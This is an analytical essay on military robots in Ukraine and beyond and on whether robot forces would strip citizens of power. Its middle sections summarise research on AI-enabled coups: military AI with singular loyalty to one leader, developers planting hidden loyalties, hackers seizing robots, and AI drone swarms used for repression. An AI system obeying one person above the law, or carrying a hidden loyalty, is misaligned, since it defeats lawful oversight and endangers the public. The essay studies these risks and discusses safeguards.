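# Military Robots, the Power of Leaders and the Power of the Public

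## Military robots today and what is in dispute

A military robot is an uncrewed machine, on the ground, in the air or at sea, that a military or police force uses to fight, guard or patrol. Armies buy them mainly to keep their own soldiers out of danger, and they have become everyday equipment in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Their spread could also affect domestic politics. A government that uses force against its own citizens has so far needed many soldiers and police officers to agree to carry it out, and some may refuse. If machines could do the work instead, a leader would need the agreement of fewer people. People disagree about how this would affect everyone else.

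No country has a *robot force*, meaning a body of military robots large and capable enough to replace human troops in most tasks. The dispute is about a force that may exist in the future, and partly about how far today's machines are from being able to replace troops in this way.

### Who chooses the target

Armed robots differ most in how late a human being can still decide what they hit.

An operator at a distance decides every shot a *remote-controlled weapon* fires. In late 2025 Ukraine's Third Army Corps put a ground vehicle armed with a machine gun into a front-line position and, by its own account, kept it there for 45 days with no soldier beside it. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, describes a remote-controlled vehicle that needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.

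Other weapons, such as the attack drones with machine vision that both armies fly in Ukraine, guide themselves only in the last stretch. The operator picks out an object, the software locks on to it, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. Until the summer of 2026 neither army had used machine vision at scale for anything more, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of an investigation by The New York Times. Because a person still picks the target, such a drone remains a remote-controlled weapon, though a more accurate one.

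An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once it is switched on. The Turkish broadcaster A News explains in a primer that the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The weapon doesn't have to look like a soldier or contain any AI.

The best-documented recent candidate is a Russian drone that exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and investigators told The New York Times that no human had picked its final target. On their account, an operator programs the drone, a mass-produced model called Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station. When the drone is close, its software searches the camera image for kinds of object it has learned to recognise, in this case probably propane tanks, and the drone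 dives at one. The drone missed because, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to get round a building near the petrol station and blew up there.

The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that flew that day sent out no radio signals. That alone proves little. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report on the case in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, notes that a drone can also fly a pre-set route to a fixed point. Investigators found stronger evidence inside the drones, which carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The data was not encrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the code, which by their account showed the kinds of target that the system had learned to attack.

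However, all of this comes from one side in a war. The Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Rzeczpospolita's version of her comment includes the condition that the findings hold up, but The Insider's does not. The case is therefore probable but not proven. Even if every detail is right, a person sent the drone to that petrol station, and the software chose only among the things it found there. That is a much narrower task than telling a rioter from a bystander. The price of the part that took over the human's last decision is harder to dismiss.

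### In use, on trial and on paper

Ukraine has put thousands of ground robots into service. In spring 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the country would acquire 25,000 of them in the first half of the year. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), that is twice the number Ukraine bought in all of 2025. The robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

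Much of that is transport. The defence ministry's software had logged nearly 168,000 supply and evacuation missions by October, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). Robots are used far less for fighting. NC13, a Ukrainian company of soldiers that specialises in armed ground robots, told AFP in April that it had made more than 100 attacks.

Deccan Herald describes one such attack, in which several small remote-controlled wagons, each with about 30 kilograms of explosives, drove at a Russian trench while an aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way. One wagon exploded and the rest waited. Two Russian soldiers then held up a cardboard surrender sign and walked over to the Ukrainian lines. In a later assault, which razomua.media reported in July 2026, a Ukrainian regiment sent at least two Droid TW 12.7 ground robots and two types of aerial drone against two occupied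 buildings, with no infantry in the line of fire. The regiment says it killed five soldiers.

The largest reported robot assault may not have happened as described. Russian channels say that 28 Ukrainian ground robots, 18 of them armed with single-shot grenade launchers, attacked near the town of Lyman in late October 2026, and that Russian drones destroyed them all. Defence24 notes that, as of 6 November, the Ukrainian command had confirmed neither the number of robots nor the outcome.

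Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the NC13 unit, said in *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) that the goal for the year was to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots. That goal comes from an enthusiast in an army desperately short of men, and meeting it would still leave two thirds of the infantry in place. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said in the same article that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory. Zinkevych himself wants a human to make the final decision to fire.

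Weapons that choose their own targets are still being tested, in some cases over inhabited cities. Ukraine says that Russia has tested autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Fedorov has said that Ukraine is running its own tests in Russian-annexed Crimea, and Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests.

Humanoid robots, which most people picture when they hear of robot soldiers, have made less progress. The Phantom MK-1, made by the San Francisco start-up Foundation Future Industries, has had the most publicity. Mike LeBlanc, the company's president and a former US Marine, told the Financial Times in the autumn of 2026 that he was in talks to supply the Israeli military with up to 1,000 of them for the tunnels under Gaza. They would look for tripwires and booby traps, and might later fight. According to Israel National News' *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas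 tunnels*, Israel has not confirmed the talks and nobody has reported a signed contract. The same article says that a BBC reporter who visited the company in June saw a robot that had no internal battery, had no protection against water or dust, and could not get up after a fall. The company promises a successor without these faults.

Two Phantoms went to Ukraine in February for reconnaissance and supply trials. It is unclear whether they handled weapons there. Arutz Sheva's *בנו של טראמפ, צה"ל ואלף רובוטים למנהרות חמאס*, the Hebrew version of the Israeli report, says the BBC wrote of trials that involved operating weapons. But in DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*, a Turkish account of a Euronews interview, the company's chief executive says weapons tests could begin next year. bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, a Ukrainian summary of a TIME report,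 mentions the Phantom as a candidate for patrolling the southern US border.

China's military work on humanoid robots is mostly planning and research. Reuters reporters, whose findings appear in Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Dance Floor to War*, reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, academic studies, patents and company documents. They found no evidence that China has deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. The documents included an army tender for one humanoid robot in May 2025, a notice four months later for a humanoid "perception and dexterous operation system", and a budget of about $300,000 in June 2026 for equipment to collect training data. The reporters could not establish whether anyone had filled the two 2025 tenders. A study from the military's National University of Defense Technology modelled six robots, some of them perhaps humanoids, clearing a building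 alongside human troops. Its authors expected the equipment to be available within five to ten years. They did not specify the robots' weapons or how the robots would deal with civilians.

Some of the jobs in these documents are closer to policing than to war. A university competition in 2025 had humanoids checking identities, inspecting discipline and patrolling military bases. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, advertises its humanoid Fuxi for sentry duty and patrol, and offers a system for a human operator to control it remotely. Chinese firms made about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, so the Chinese army could easily find a domestic supplier. The US Army also opened a competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities" in 2025, with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts, which is very little for a weapons programme.

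Forecasts about humanoids often use the timeframe "five to ten years", but not always for the same development. The Chinese study applied it to the equipment of a single urban assault force with six robots. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Reuters that humanoids are not practical on the battlefield now but could well be by then. LeBlanc, who sells humanoids, is the only one of the three to predict something close to a robot force. In Rzeczpospolita's *Firma związana z Trumpem ma wysłać roboty humanoidalne do walk*, he expects humanoids, ground vehicles and drones to do most of the serious fighting within that time, with people left for special operations.

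Fake videos of Chinese humanoids at rifle practice drew hundreds of thousands of views in early 2026, some with the claim that China had deployed more than 10,000 robot soldiers. Steinwehr (2026), in *Fact check*, showed that AI had generated them, pointing to a rifle magazine that vanishes between two shots and a robot that passes through a stack of sandbags. The Chinese military has also published an AI-generated montage, in which robots overwhelm Taiwan's defences. Real humanoids in Chinese cities have so far walked alongside police patrols and directed traffic.

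### Three meanings of "powerless"

People who say that robots would leave citizens powerless can mean any of three things.

Citizens are powerless *by force* if they cannot resist the government in a fight. They are powerless *by cooperation* if they cannot stop it by withholding what it needs, such as their work, taxes, obedience or military service. They are powerless *by vote* if they cannot remove it at an election.

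The differences matter because a robot force would not affect all three equally. Few unarmed populations could defeat a modern army even now, so the loss in the first sense may be small. The direct loss would be to the public's power to withhold cooperation, above all military service. Soldiers are also citizens who can refuse to serve, but a government with robots could do without them. It would still need taxes, harvests and electricity, which robots that only fight do not supply.

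Military robots could weaken the power of voting even though they do not alter ballots. An election removes a leader only if officials and armed forces act on the result, so a leader with a robot force that obeyed him regardless could lose and still stay in office. Voters can prevent such a force from being put in place, but they may not be able to remove it afterwards.

### Three positions and five questions

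Some argue that a robot force would leave citizens defenceless against their own government, because a leader could put down protests, break strikes and ignore an election without needing any soldier to agree.

Others reply that a robot force would still depend on people to build, program, repair, supply and command it. Those people could refuse, as soldiers have, so the leader would still depend on others, though a different group.

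The remaining position is that voters would see the danger early and demand *placement limits*, which are rules on where a government may station or operate armed robots. The army could then send robots to a foreign front while having none in its own cities.

These positions can overlap. Someone may think that a robot force would be as dangerous as the first position holds and also that voters will never allow one. Five questions of fact do most of the dividing:

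1. Does refusal by soldiers protect citizens? *Refusal* here covers soldiers or police who decline, delay or evade an order to use force against their fellow citizens; *defection* is refusal that goes as far as leaving the government's side or joining its opponents. If refusal has seldom stopped a determined leader, citizens lose less when robots make it impossible.
2. Do robots remove the need for people, or only reduce it? The number left matters, and so does how easily a leader could replace them. A few hundred well-paid technicians are easier to pick for loyalty than a hundred thousand conscripts.
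3. Will the public object? The same machine that could patrol a voter's street might also keep her son out of a trench, and she may care more about the trench.
4. Does objection change policy? In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, and a month later a treaty conference in Geneva settled for two more years of talks, A News reports.
5. Do limits last? A placement limit has to bind the very leader who commands the robots, at the moment when he most wants to move them.

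## The case that robot forces would leave citizens powerless

Some people think a robot force would leave citizens powerless. They believe the public's main protection against a government that stops obeying the law is that its leader needs willing soldiers and police officers, and that machines would remove this protection.

### Rulers have needed many people to apply force

In January 1788, Americans were debating whether to adopt a constitution that allowed a national army, and critics feared that the federal government would build up that army and turn it on the states. In *Federalist, no. 46*, James Madison thought the fear far-fetched but, for the sake of argument, assumed an army as large as the country could support and entirely devoted to the federal government. He estimated that no country could keep more than one hundredth of its population in a standing army, which for the United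 States meant 25,000 to 30,000 men at most. They would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, or roughly 17 to 20 for every regular soldier.

Besides numbers, Madison relied on the state governments, which appointed the militia's officers and could organise resistance. He considered this a bigger obstacle to a tyrant than the weapons themselves. He thought arms alone might be enough to free the peoples of Europe from their kings, and that arms combined with their own local governments certainly would be.

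Madison's arithmetic only works if soldiers are people. An army drawn from the population can't grow larger than the rest of the population can feed and equip. The size of a robot force is limited instead by money, materials and industrial capacity. A rich enough government could in principle own more armed robots than the country has adult citizens, which would reverse Madison's ratio.

However, much of the advantage he described had disappeared before anyone built a military robot. The literature review in von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) found little correlation across countries between a heavily armed citizenry and democracy. One explanation is that modern governments have much better weapons. Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi in 2011. So the public's most important loss would be the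 people inside the army.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski called the share of a population that serves in its armed forces the *military participation ratio*, and argued that societies tend to be more equal where the ratio is high. Von Knebel reports that leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights to the men they were calling up, and that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. On this account, rulers gave ordinary people a say because they needed them as soldiers. A government that fights with robots does not have that reason, though it may still have to bargain with citizens over the taxes that pay for the robots.

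Large armies also frighten the rulers who command them. Political scientists call this the *guardianship dilemma*: an army strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him. By Milan Svolik's count, coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. He explains them as bargains that broke down. The army uses its strength to demand policies it likes, and it may try to overthrow the ruler when it believes he has broken the deal.

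McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, accept that rulers face this problem but think the usual account of it is wrong, and they use a small model to show why. An army with resources *m* beats an opponent of strength *x* with probability p(x) = m / (m + x), if its general is of ordinary competence. The ruler's own guards have strength 1, and some outside enemy has strength *T*. A loyal general receives a benefit *b* if he beats the enemy. A general who stages a coup pays a cost *c* and then has to beat both the guards and the enemy, but receives 1 if he manages it. He therefore stays loyal when

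p(T) × [p(1) − b] ≤ c.

For example, if m = 3, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, the left side is 0.34 against a weak enemy (T = 1), so the general rebels. Against a strong enemy (T = 9), it drops to 0.11 and he stays loyal, because he gains little by seizing a state that is about to fall. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that grave threats keep armies loyal as long as the ruler knows how grave they are. The danger arises when the generals know more about the threat than the ruler does, because the ruler may then give them more strength than they need against the enemy.

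In both the traditional account and this one, the danger comes from a general who wants to rule, and a robot has no such wish. If nobody in the chain of command could turn the force against the ruler, the inequality would no longer matter, and he could make *m* as large as his budget allowed without the risk of a coup that has always come with a strong army.

For citizens, an army's failure to stop an uprising matters more than a coup. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can also abandon a ruler this way. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers may have little reason to save the ruler and can stay in barracks. The formal model in *Repressive agent defections* (2019) also assumes that leaders can't repress alone and must rely on agents who may not carry out their orders.

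In *Considerations for the Study of Combat-Capable Robots*, Shelby writes that many of Bashar al-Assad's soldiers in Syria were unwilling to kill civilians and deserted, and that robots would have carried on because they feel nothing. But Assad kept fighting for years after those desertions, so the example is stronger evidence that soldiers will refuse to kill civilians than that their refusal restrains a leader.

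### How a lawful leader could get a loyal robot force

Even military robots with no ambitions of their own would have to obey somebody. The most detailed account of whom they might obey is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It was published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They say that neither exists yet.

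The central term in Davidson and his co-authors' argument is *singular loyalty*, which describes an AI system that obeys one person or a small group above the law and the institution it serves. Human armies seldom have this kind of loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors think mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader who wanted to break the law would have to win over many soldiers who expect their colleagues to refuse. With robots, the leader would only have to get his way on how they are programmed.

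They think there will be pressure to make military AI follow the law and that armed forces will be cautious, so they don't expect an elected president to end up automatically with machines that obey him personally. But they see several ways it could still happen.

A leader could most simply gain control of military robots through the office he already holds. In many countries the head of state is formally the head of the armed forces, so a demand that the robots obey him sounds like ordinary civilian control. In Daniel Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that under current law it might be completely legal to program robots to follow only the commander-in-chief's instructions. He cited no statute, and a court might disagree. But laws on military obedience were written for human soldiers, who can judge an order by their own knowledge of right and wrong. Lawmakers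 have had little reason to say what a machine should do in their place.

Vague rules could also lead robots to obey illegal orders. In one scenario in Forethought's report, a country buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots carry out an illegal order in some situations, although no one decided that they should.

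A better rule would be hard to write. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If the operators go, the machine has to check whether its orders are legal. To stop a coup, it would sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insists is legal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis in which courts and ministers disagree about what the law is. Generals may not want a weapon that does this, since it could also refuse an order by mistake, possibly in the middle of a war. Davidson and his co-authors add that a leader with good AI advisers could word orders to pass whatever test the robots apply.

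Finally, a government that believes it is about to be attacked may rush robots into service before anyone has settled these questions. It may regard the risk of a coup as speculative compared with the risk of defeat. People are also least inclined to argue with the commander-in-chief during a war. This scenario is hypothetical, but the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly an army short of soldiers will adopt uncrewed weapons.

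Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, reaches much the same conclusion in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that an autocracy run with AI would not have that limit. His most extreme example is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, each carrying powerful AI and all coordinated by a still more powerful AI. He writes that such a swarm could defeat any army and could suppress dissent by following every citizen around.

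He also worries about democracies. He supports giving them AI weapons because he sees no other way to hold off autocracies. But their safeguards against turning the army on the public depend on such an operation needing many people, and with AI tools it needs very few. He fears too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

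One reply to Amodei is that people could build their own drones. He answers that this would work only for someone with comparably powerful AI, which the general public would not have. Even a balance of power between countries would not help, since each government could still use its machines against its own population. This answer is persuasive if a few companies and states remain the only ones to control such AI. Von Knebel mentions the possibility that fully autonomous weapons will instead become widely available to non-state groups over the next two decades. Rulers would then have reason to fear a revolt again, which would restore some of Madison's balance, but terrorists could also get the same weapons.

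Amodei does not estimate what his swarm of billions of drones would cost, how long it would take to build, or how anyone would keep it charged and repaired. His swarm is best read as a worst case. His narrower claim, that using force takes fewer and fewer people, does not depend on a swarm of that size.

### Why part of the army may be enough

Davidson and his co-authors argue that if a country automated only a fraction of its forces, the human majority might still not keep the robots in check. They write that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, units of several hundred soldiers each, when the plotters kept everybody else from intervening.

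Davidson explained the mechanism to Filan, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to shoot at one another, so in a crisis most try to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to make everyone believe that they have already won. They capture the radio station and the main government buildings, announce that the senior generals support them, and wait. Each soldier who hears no objection assumes that the others have accepted the new leaders, and keeps quiet himself. A regime can fall this way even if most of its army would have preferred to defend it.

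Davidson's rough estimate was that 10% of military robots would be enough for a coup if they were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% had instructions to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. A rule to do nothing when in doubt would allow the coup in this case, even though it sounds like a sensible safety measure for an armed robot.

The figure is a guess, and it assumes that everyone else stays passive. Davidson conceded to Filan that one third of an army can't beat the other two thirds if those two thirds know that they all feel the same way. So a largely human army with working communications and officers who trust one another would be a serious obstacle. Robots would change who makes up the active minority. A plotter now has to recruit several hundred people who will storm a parliament, any of whom may report him beforehand. With loyal machines he could skip recruitment, which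 is probably where most plots in a stable democracy would fail.

People other than the leader could also exploit robot forces. Forethought's report describes developers who build a hidden loyalty to themselves into military AI, hackers who take over robots that share a software flaw, and a company or official who secretly manufactures a private robot army. These routes need even more advanced AI than the leader's. They also bring back the guardianship dilemma in a new form, since a ruler who no longer has to trust his generals has to trust whoever supplied the machines. That might make a cautious ruler hesitate, but citizens would face an unaccountable robot force whoever controlled it.

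### When repression costs less than giving way

The argument so far shows that a leader could use force without many helpers. Whether he would want to depends on what he stands to gain. According to an influential theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, elites dislike democracy because voters may tax and redistribute their wealth, but accept it when they would lose more by resisting it. Earl Grey reportedly said that his reform of the British electoral system was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

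A simple version of the condition is that an elite facing a discontented public will repress it when

K + qL + S < C.

Here *C* is what the elite would lose by conceding power. *K* is the direct cost of repression, such as pay, equipment and casualties. *q* is the chance that repression fails, for instance because the troops refuse orders, and *L* is what the elite loses if it fails. *S* is the income lost when people strike, leave the country or work badly under violent repression.

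Military robots lower *K* and *q*. They need no pensions and leave no grieving families. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. That estimate is for work in general, and a combat robot would cost more because people would try to destroy it. The larger effect is probably on *q*, because if the elite could lose everything, even a small chance of mutiny makes repression not worth the risk.

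In a made-up example, the elite has a total income of 100, all of which it would lose in a revolution, and democracy would cost it 20. Repression with human troops costs 5 directly, has a 10% chance of failing (an expected loss of 10), and leads to strikes that cost another 10. The total is 5 + 10 + 10 = 25, so the elite prefers to concede democracy. Robots cut the direct cost to 3 and the chance of failure to 2%. The total falls to 3 + 2 + 10 = 15, so the elite prefers to repress.

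But if it loses 18 from strikes instead of 10, the total with robots is 23 and the elite still concedes. Even robots that never failed would lower the total only to 21. Robots that can fight but not work do not change *S*, so citizens who can stop the economy by withholding cooperation are not yet powerless.

Pessimists answer that automation will spread beyond the army. A strike hurts because someone needs the work the strikers refuse to do. If machines can grow food, run power stations and write software, a strike does the government little harm, and neither does refusing military service once nobody wants conscripts. Forethought's report says that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective after a coup, and that a new ruler could eventually replace even his own supporters. Von Knebel also expects automation to weaken workers' bargaining power, and says it may concentrate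 wealth. Greater inequality would raise *C*, because voters would have more to gain from redistribution and the rich would have more to lose. All the terms would then move toward repression.

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, makes a related argument in his lecture *Democracy and Robots*. He assumes that a state can make what it wants, buy it or take it, and that it prefers to take when taking is cheap. A government does not repress people when repression costs more than it can extract from them. He argues that over the modern period labour became more expensive and wealth harder to seize, which encouraged both democracy and the end of colonial empires. In his account, military robots would reverse much of this by making it cheaper to occupy foreign territory, and the same machines could also patrol cities at home.

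Gartzke also considers citizens' political preferences. If most citizens want roughly similar things, fighting over their differences is futile and democracy can work. If many hold views far from the middle, conflict becomes more likely, unless rebels would lose too much by fighting. When repression is easy, democracy tends to weaken here too, because the government no longer has to take the groups far from the middle into account.

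He allows one exception, which is that governments can't coerce knowledge work. A soldier can force someone to dig but has trouble telling whether an engineer is really thinking, so a state that depends on its engineers and scientists has to reward them. This protects a minority with scarce skills more than everyone else, and only for as long as people do that work better or more cheaply than AI. Gartzke's slides contain no data on these relationships, so they are more useful for understanding the argument than for judging how strong the effects would be.

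A more basic doubt is that elites may not usually have extended the vote out of fear, in which case easier repression would matter less. After reviewing the research, von Knebel thinks it unlikely that fear of being overthrown was the main force behind modern democracy, and gives more weight to the need for soldiers and educated workers. But he deliberately concentrates on transitions that regimes led themselves and mostly leaves out revolutions, where one would expect elites to be most frightened. Even if he is right, automation would still put democracy at risk, because machines would replace soldiers and educated workers.

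The same inequality applies to a president in an established democracy who has lost an election and is considering staying in power. *C* is what he loses by leaving office, which might include his freedom if he faces prosecution. An unlawful order to the army is normally so likely to fail that *qL* outweighs *C*, so he leaves. A robot force that obeyed him would remove that deterrent.

### Fifty units, five control points or one controller

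A short calculation with made-up probabilities illustrates why the number of people involved matters so much.

Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if 50 units all carry it out, and each unit obeys with probability 0.95, whatever the others do. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Now suppose robots replace the units, and the order has to pass through five people who control them. If each person also obeys with probability 0.95, the chance that all five obey is about 77%. If a single loyal controller is enough, the order always goes through.

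The leader can improve his odds further by choosing whom he appoints. If selection raises each person's chance of obeying to 99%, all five controllers would obey about 95% of the time, while 50 units with the same individual chance would all obey only about 61% of the time. Five loyalists are also much easier to find than loyal commanders and crews for 50 units.

Two parts of this are unrealistic. One is the assumption that a leader needs every unit, which he seldom does. If 45 of the 50 are enough, human units that each obey with probability 0.95 will give him the support he needs about 96% of the time, so he has little need for robots.

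The other problem is that soldiers do not decide independently. Dragu and Lupu (2018), in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, model what happens when a leader orders a crackdown on an opposition that has grown strong. Agents who expect their colleagues to disobey are likely to disobey too, so both refusal and obedience can spread quickly through a force. A leader who foresees disobedience is less likely to give the order.

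Copying can help or hurt the leader, depending on how many units he needs. Suppose all 50 units copy one another, so that either all of them obey or none does. If he needs every unit, copying raises his chance of getting them from 8% to 95%. But if he needs only 30, and each unit obeys with probability 0.8, copying lowers his chance of getting enough units from more than 99.9% to 80%, and the rest of the time he has no army at all.

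The second case is closer to a real crackdown, and it suggests that the calculation with 50 independent units is wrong about why large numbers of soldiers protect citizens. They do so mainly because soldiers watch one another, so one unit's refusal can lead the rest to refuse. A robot's obedience doesn't depend on what the robots beside it do. Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore prevent both individual refusals and their spread, and preventing the spread matters more if the leader can manage without a few units.

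Robots that run the same software would all respond to an order in the same way. If their developers succeeded in making them refuse unlawful orders, they would all refuse at once, more dependably than any human army. But the developers could also make them all obey one man. The outcome would depend on decisions a few people had made years earlier, perhaps without a crisis in mind.

### What the argument assumes

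This could happen only if robots were good enough to replace soldiers and police officers among civilians, and today's are not. According to Forethought's 2025 report, many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, though there is broad disagreement about this. A fighting robot also needs a reliable body and a power supply. But a tyrant who only wants to frighten people off the streets can use much cruder robots than a democratic army would accept, because the tyrant doesn't need them to avoid hitting bystanders.

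The robots also have to be deployed widely and in the right places, since a thousand machines on a distant front cannot control a capital. The claim that a few battalions are enough holds only if the human soldiers stay passive or cannot coordinate. A country that kept most of its army human, and kept those soldiers able to communicate with each other, would still have much of the protection it has now.

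Finally, the argument assumes that very few people control the robots, and technology does less to settle this assumption than the others. An army could require several officials to approve any large use of robots at home, or buy its machines from competing suppliers. Davidson and his co-authors recommend safeguards of this kind and believe they could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early enough. There is reason for caution about relying on several officials. Requiring five to approve makes refusal possible again, but if each would obey an unlawful order 95% of the time, they would stop it in fewer than one case in four. A president who can dismiss them may be able to prevent even those refusals.

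## The case that a robot force would still need people

Sceptics doubt that a handful of loyal people could run a robot force, because even a weapon that chooses its own targets needs somebody to send it out, load it, charge it and keep its radio link open. How much this need for people protects citizens depends partly on how long a ruler has to keep the machines running, which may be a few days to take a capital or years to control a country.

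### From one city to a whole country

Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a few thousand robots might be enough to take power. Governing afterwards takes a far larger force. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) studied how many soldiers and police officers various powers had used to keep order in troubled countries. He argued that the number depends mainly on population and very little on the number of rebels, because most of the force protects people where they live, controls their movements and cuts rebels off from support. The usual measure is the *force ratio*, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants.

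The last column below applies his ratios to a country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States.

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Same ratio in a country of 340 million |
|---|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 0.7 million |
| US police, 1993 | 2.3 | 0.8 million |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 | 1.9 million |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 2.2 million |
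| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | 6.8 million |
| Northern Ireland, before the peace process | about 20 | 6.8 million |

Twenty per 1,000 has become a rule of thumb. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, and adding police officers at the 1993 ratio would bring the total to about 2.1 million. That is less than a third of the 6.8 million that rule implies, and many of the military personnel are abroad, at sea or in support jobs.

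But the evidence for the rule is weak. Quinlivan used 20 per 1,000 to describe two British campaigns and never presented it as a requirement. He called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive". He counted the forces that governments had deployed, whether or not they succeeded, and did not test whether smaller forces would have failed. The U.S. Army's counterinsurgency doctrine later described 20 per 1,000 as often considered the minimum, and an article the Army published notes that this number appears to come from Quinlivan's work.

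The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies past wars, analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and found that outcomes closely followed the number of government troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. By that measure, a government would need 200,000 troops against 20,000 insurgents and five million against 500,000, whatever the country's population.

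Quinlivan's cases also suggest that resistance matters at least as much as population. In defeated Germany, 2.2 constables per 1,000 people were enough to keep public order and control the black market. Northern Ireland had nine times as many security personnel per head, and they stayed for more than 25 years. A ruler whose people mostly obeyed him might manage with the police he already had. The 6.8 million figure is better read as an estimate for a country where many people fight the government or shelter those who do.

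### How many machines could do the work

Nobody could fill 6.8 million posts with humanoid robots today. The research firm Omdia estimates that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* cites a higher estimate of 16,000 from Counterpoint Research. Even the higher number is less than a quarter of one per cent of what the rule of thumb would require. If the robots were good enough at the job, however, a single year's output might be enough to occupy Washington, D.C., whose 700,000 residents would call for 14,000 security personnel at the same ratio.

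Output is also growing fast. Makers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, against 5,100 a year earlier, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a forecast of 60,000 for the full year and 500,000 by 2030. At 500,000 a year, building 6.8 million would take nearly 14 years, even if one government bought them all and none broke. But if output doubled every year after 2030, the total built would pass 6.8 million during 2033. The sceptics' argument from production numbers may therefore hold for only about ten years.

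A robot force could also be smaller than the human force it replaced. Quinlivan's figures include people who are asleep or off duty. A soldier might be on duty for 84 of the 168 hours in a week during an emergency, and for 42 in a routine that he can keep up for years. A robot that spent a quarter of its time charging or under repair would be available for 126 hours. It would do the work of one and a half soldiers in an emergency or three in the long-term routine, so 4.5 million or 2.3 million machines could replace 6.8 million people.

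Cameras, phone tracking and aerial drones would reduce the number further, because a force that knows where trouble is doesn't have to guard every corner. Nobody has measured by how much. If surveillance let each robot cover four times the ground, the range would fall to between 570,000 and 1.1 million. *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, has said that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. If military robots were half as efficient as soldiers, that would double the range to between 1.1 and 2.3 million. These assumptions are rough, so they support only an order-of-magnitude estimate of about a million machines.

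Robots would save even more in a foreign occupation, because they don't need to go home. Quinlivan calculated that an army with a fifth of its troops deployed on six-month tours can give each soldier 24 months between tours. If it deploys a third, the break falls to 12 months, and he expected the strain to make many soldiers leave the service. To give soldiers the longer break, an army needs five for every one it deploys, while a robot force would need only spares.

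A robot force could also use drones instead of humanoids. More than 500 Ukrainian companies made 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, so a large industrial state could already build flying weapons by the million. Most of these fly once and explode. They can kill people in a street or frighten them out of it, but they can't search a flat, make an arrest or guard a warehouse. A ruler who only wanted to terrorise people could make do with them, but collecting taxes and keeping ports working and shops open would take machines or people on the ground.

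### The people behind uncrewed weapons

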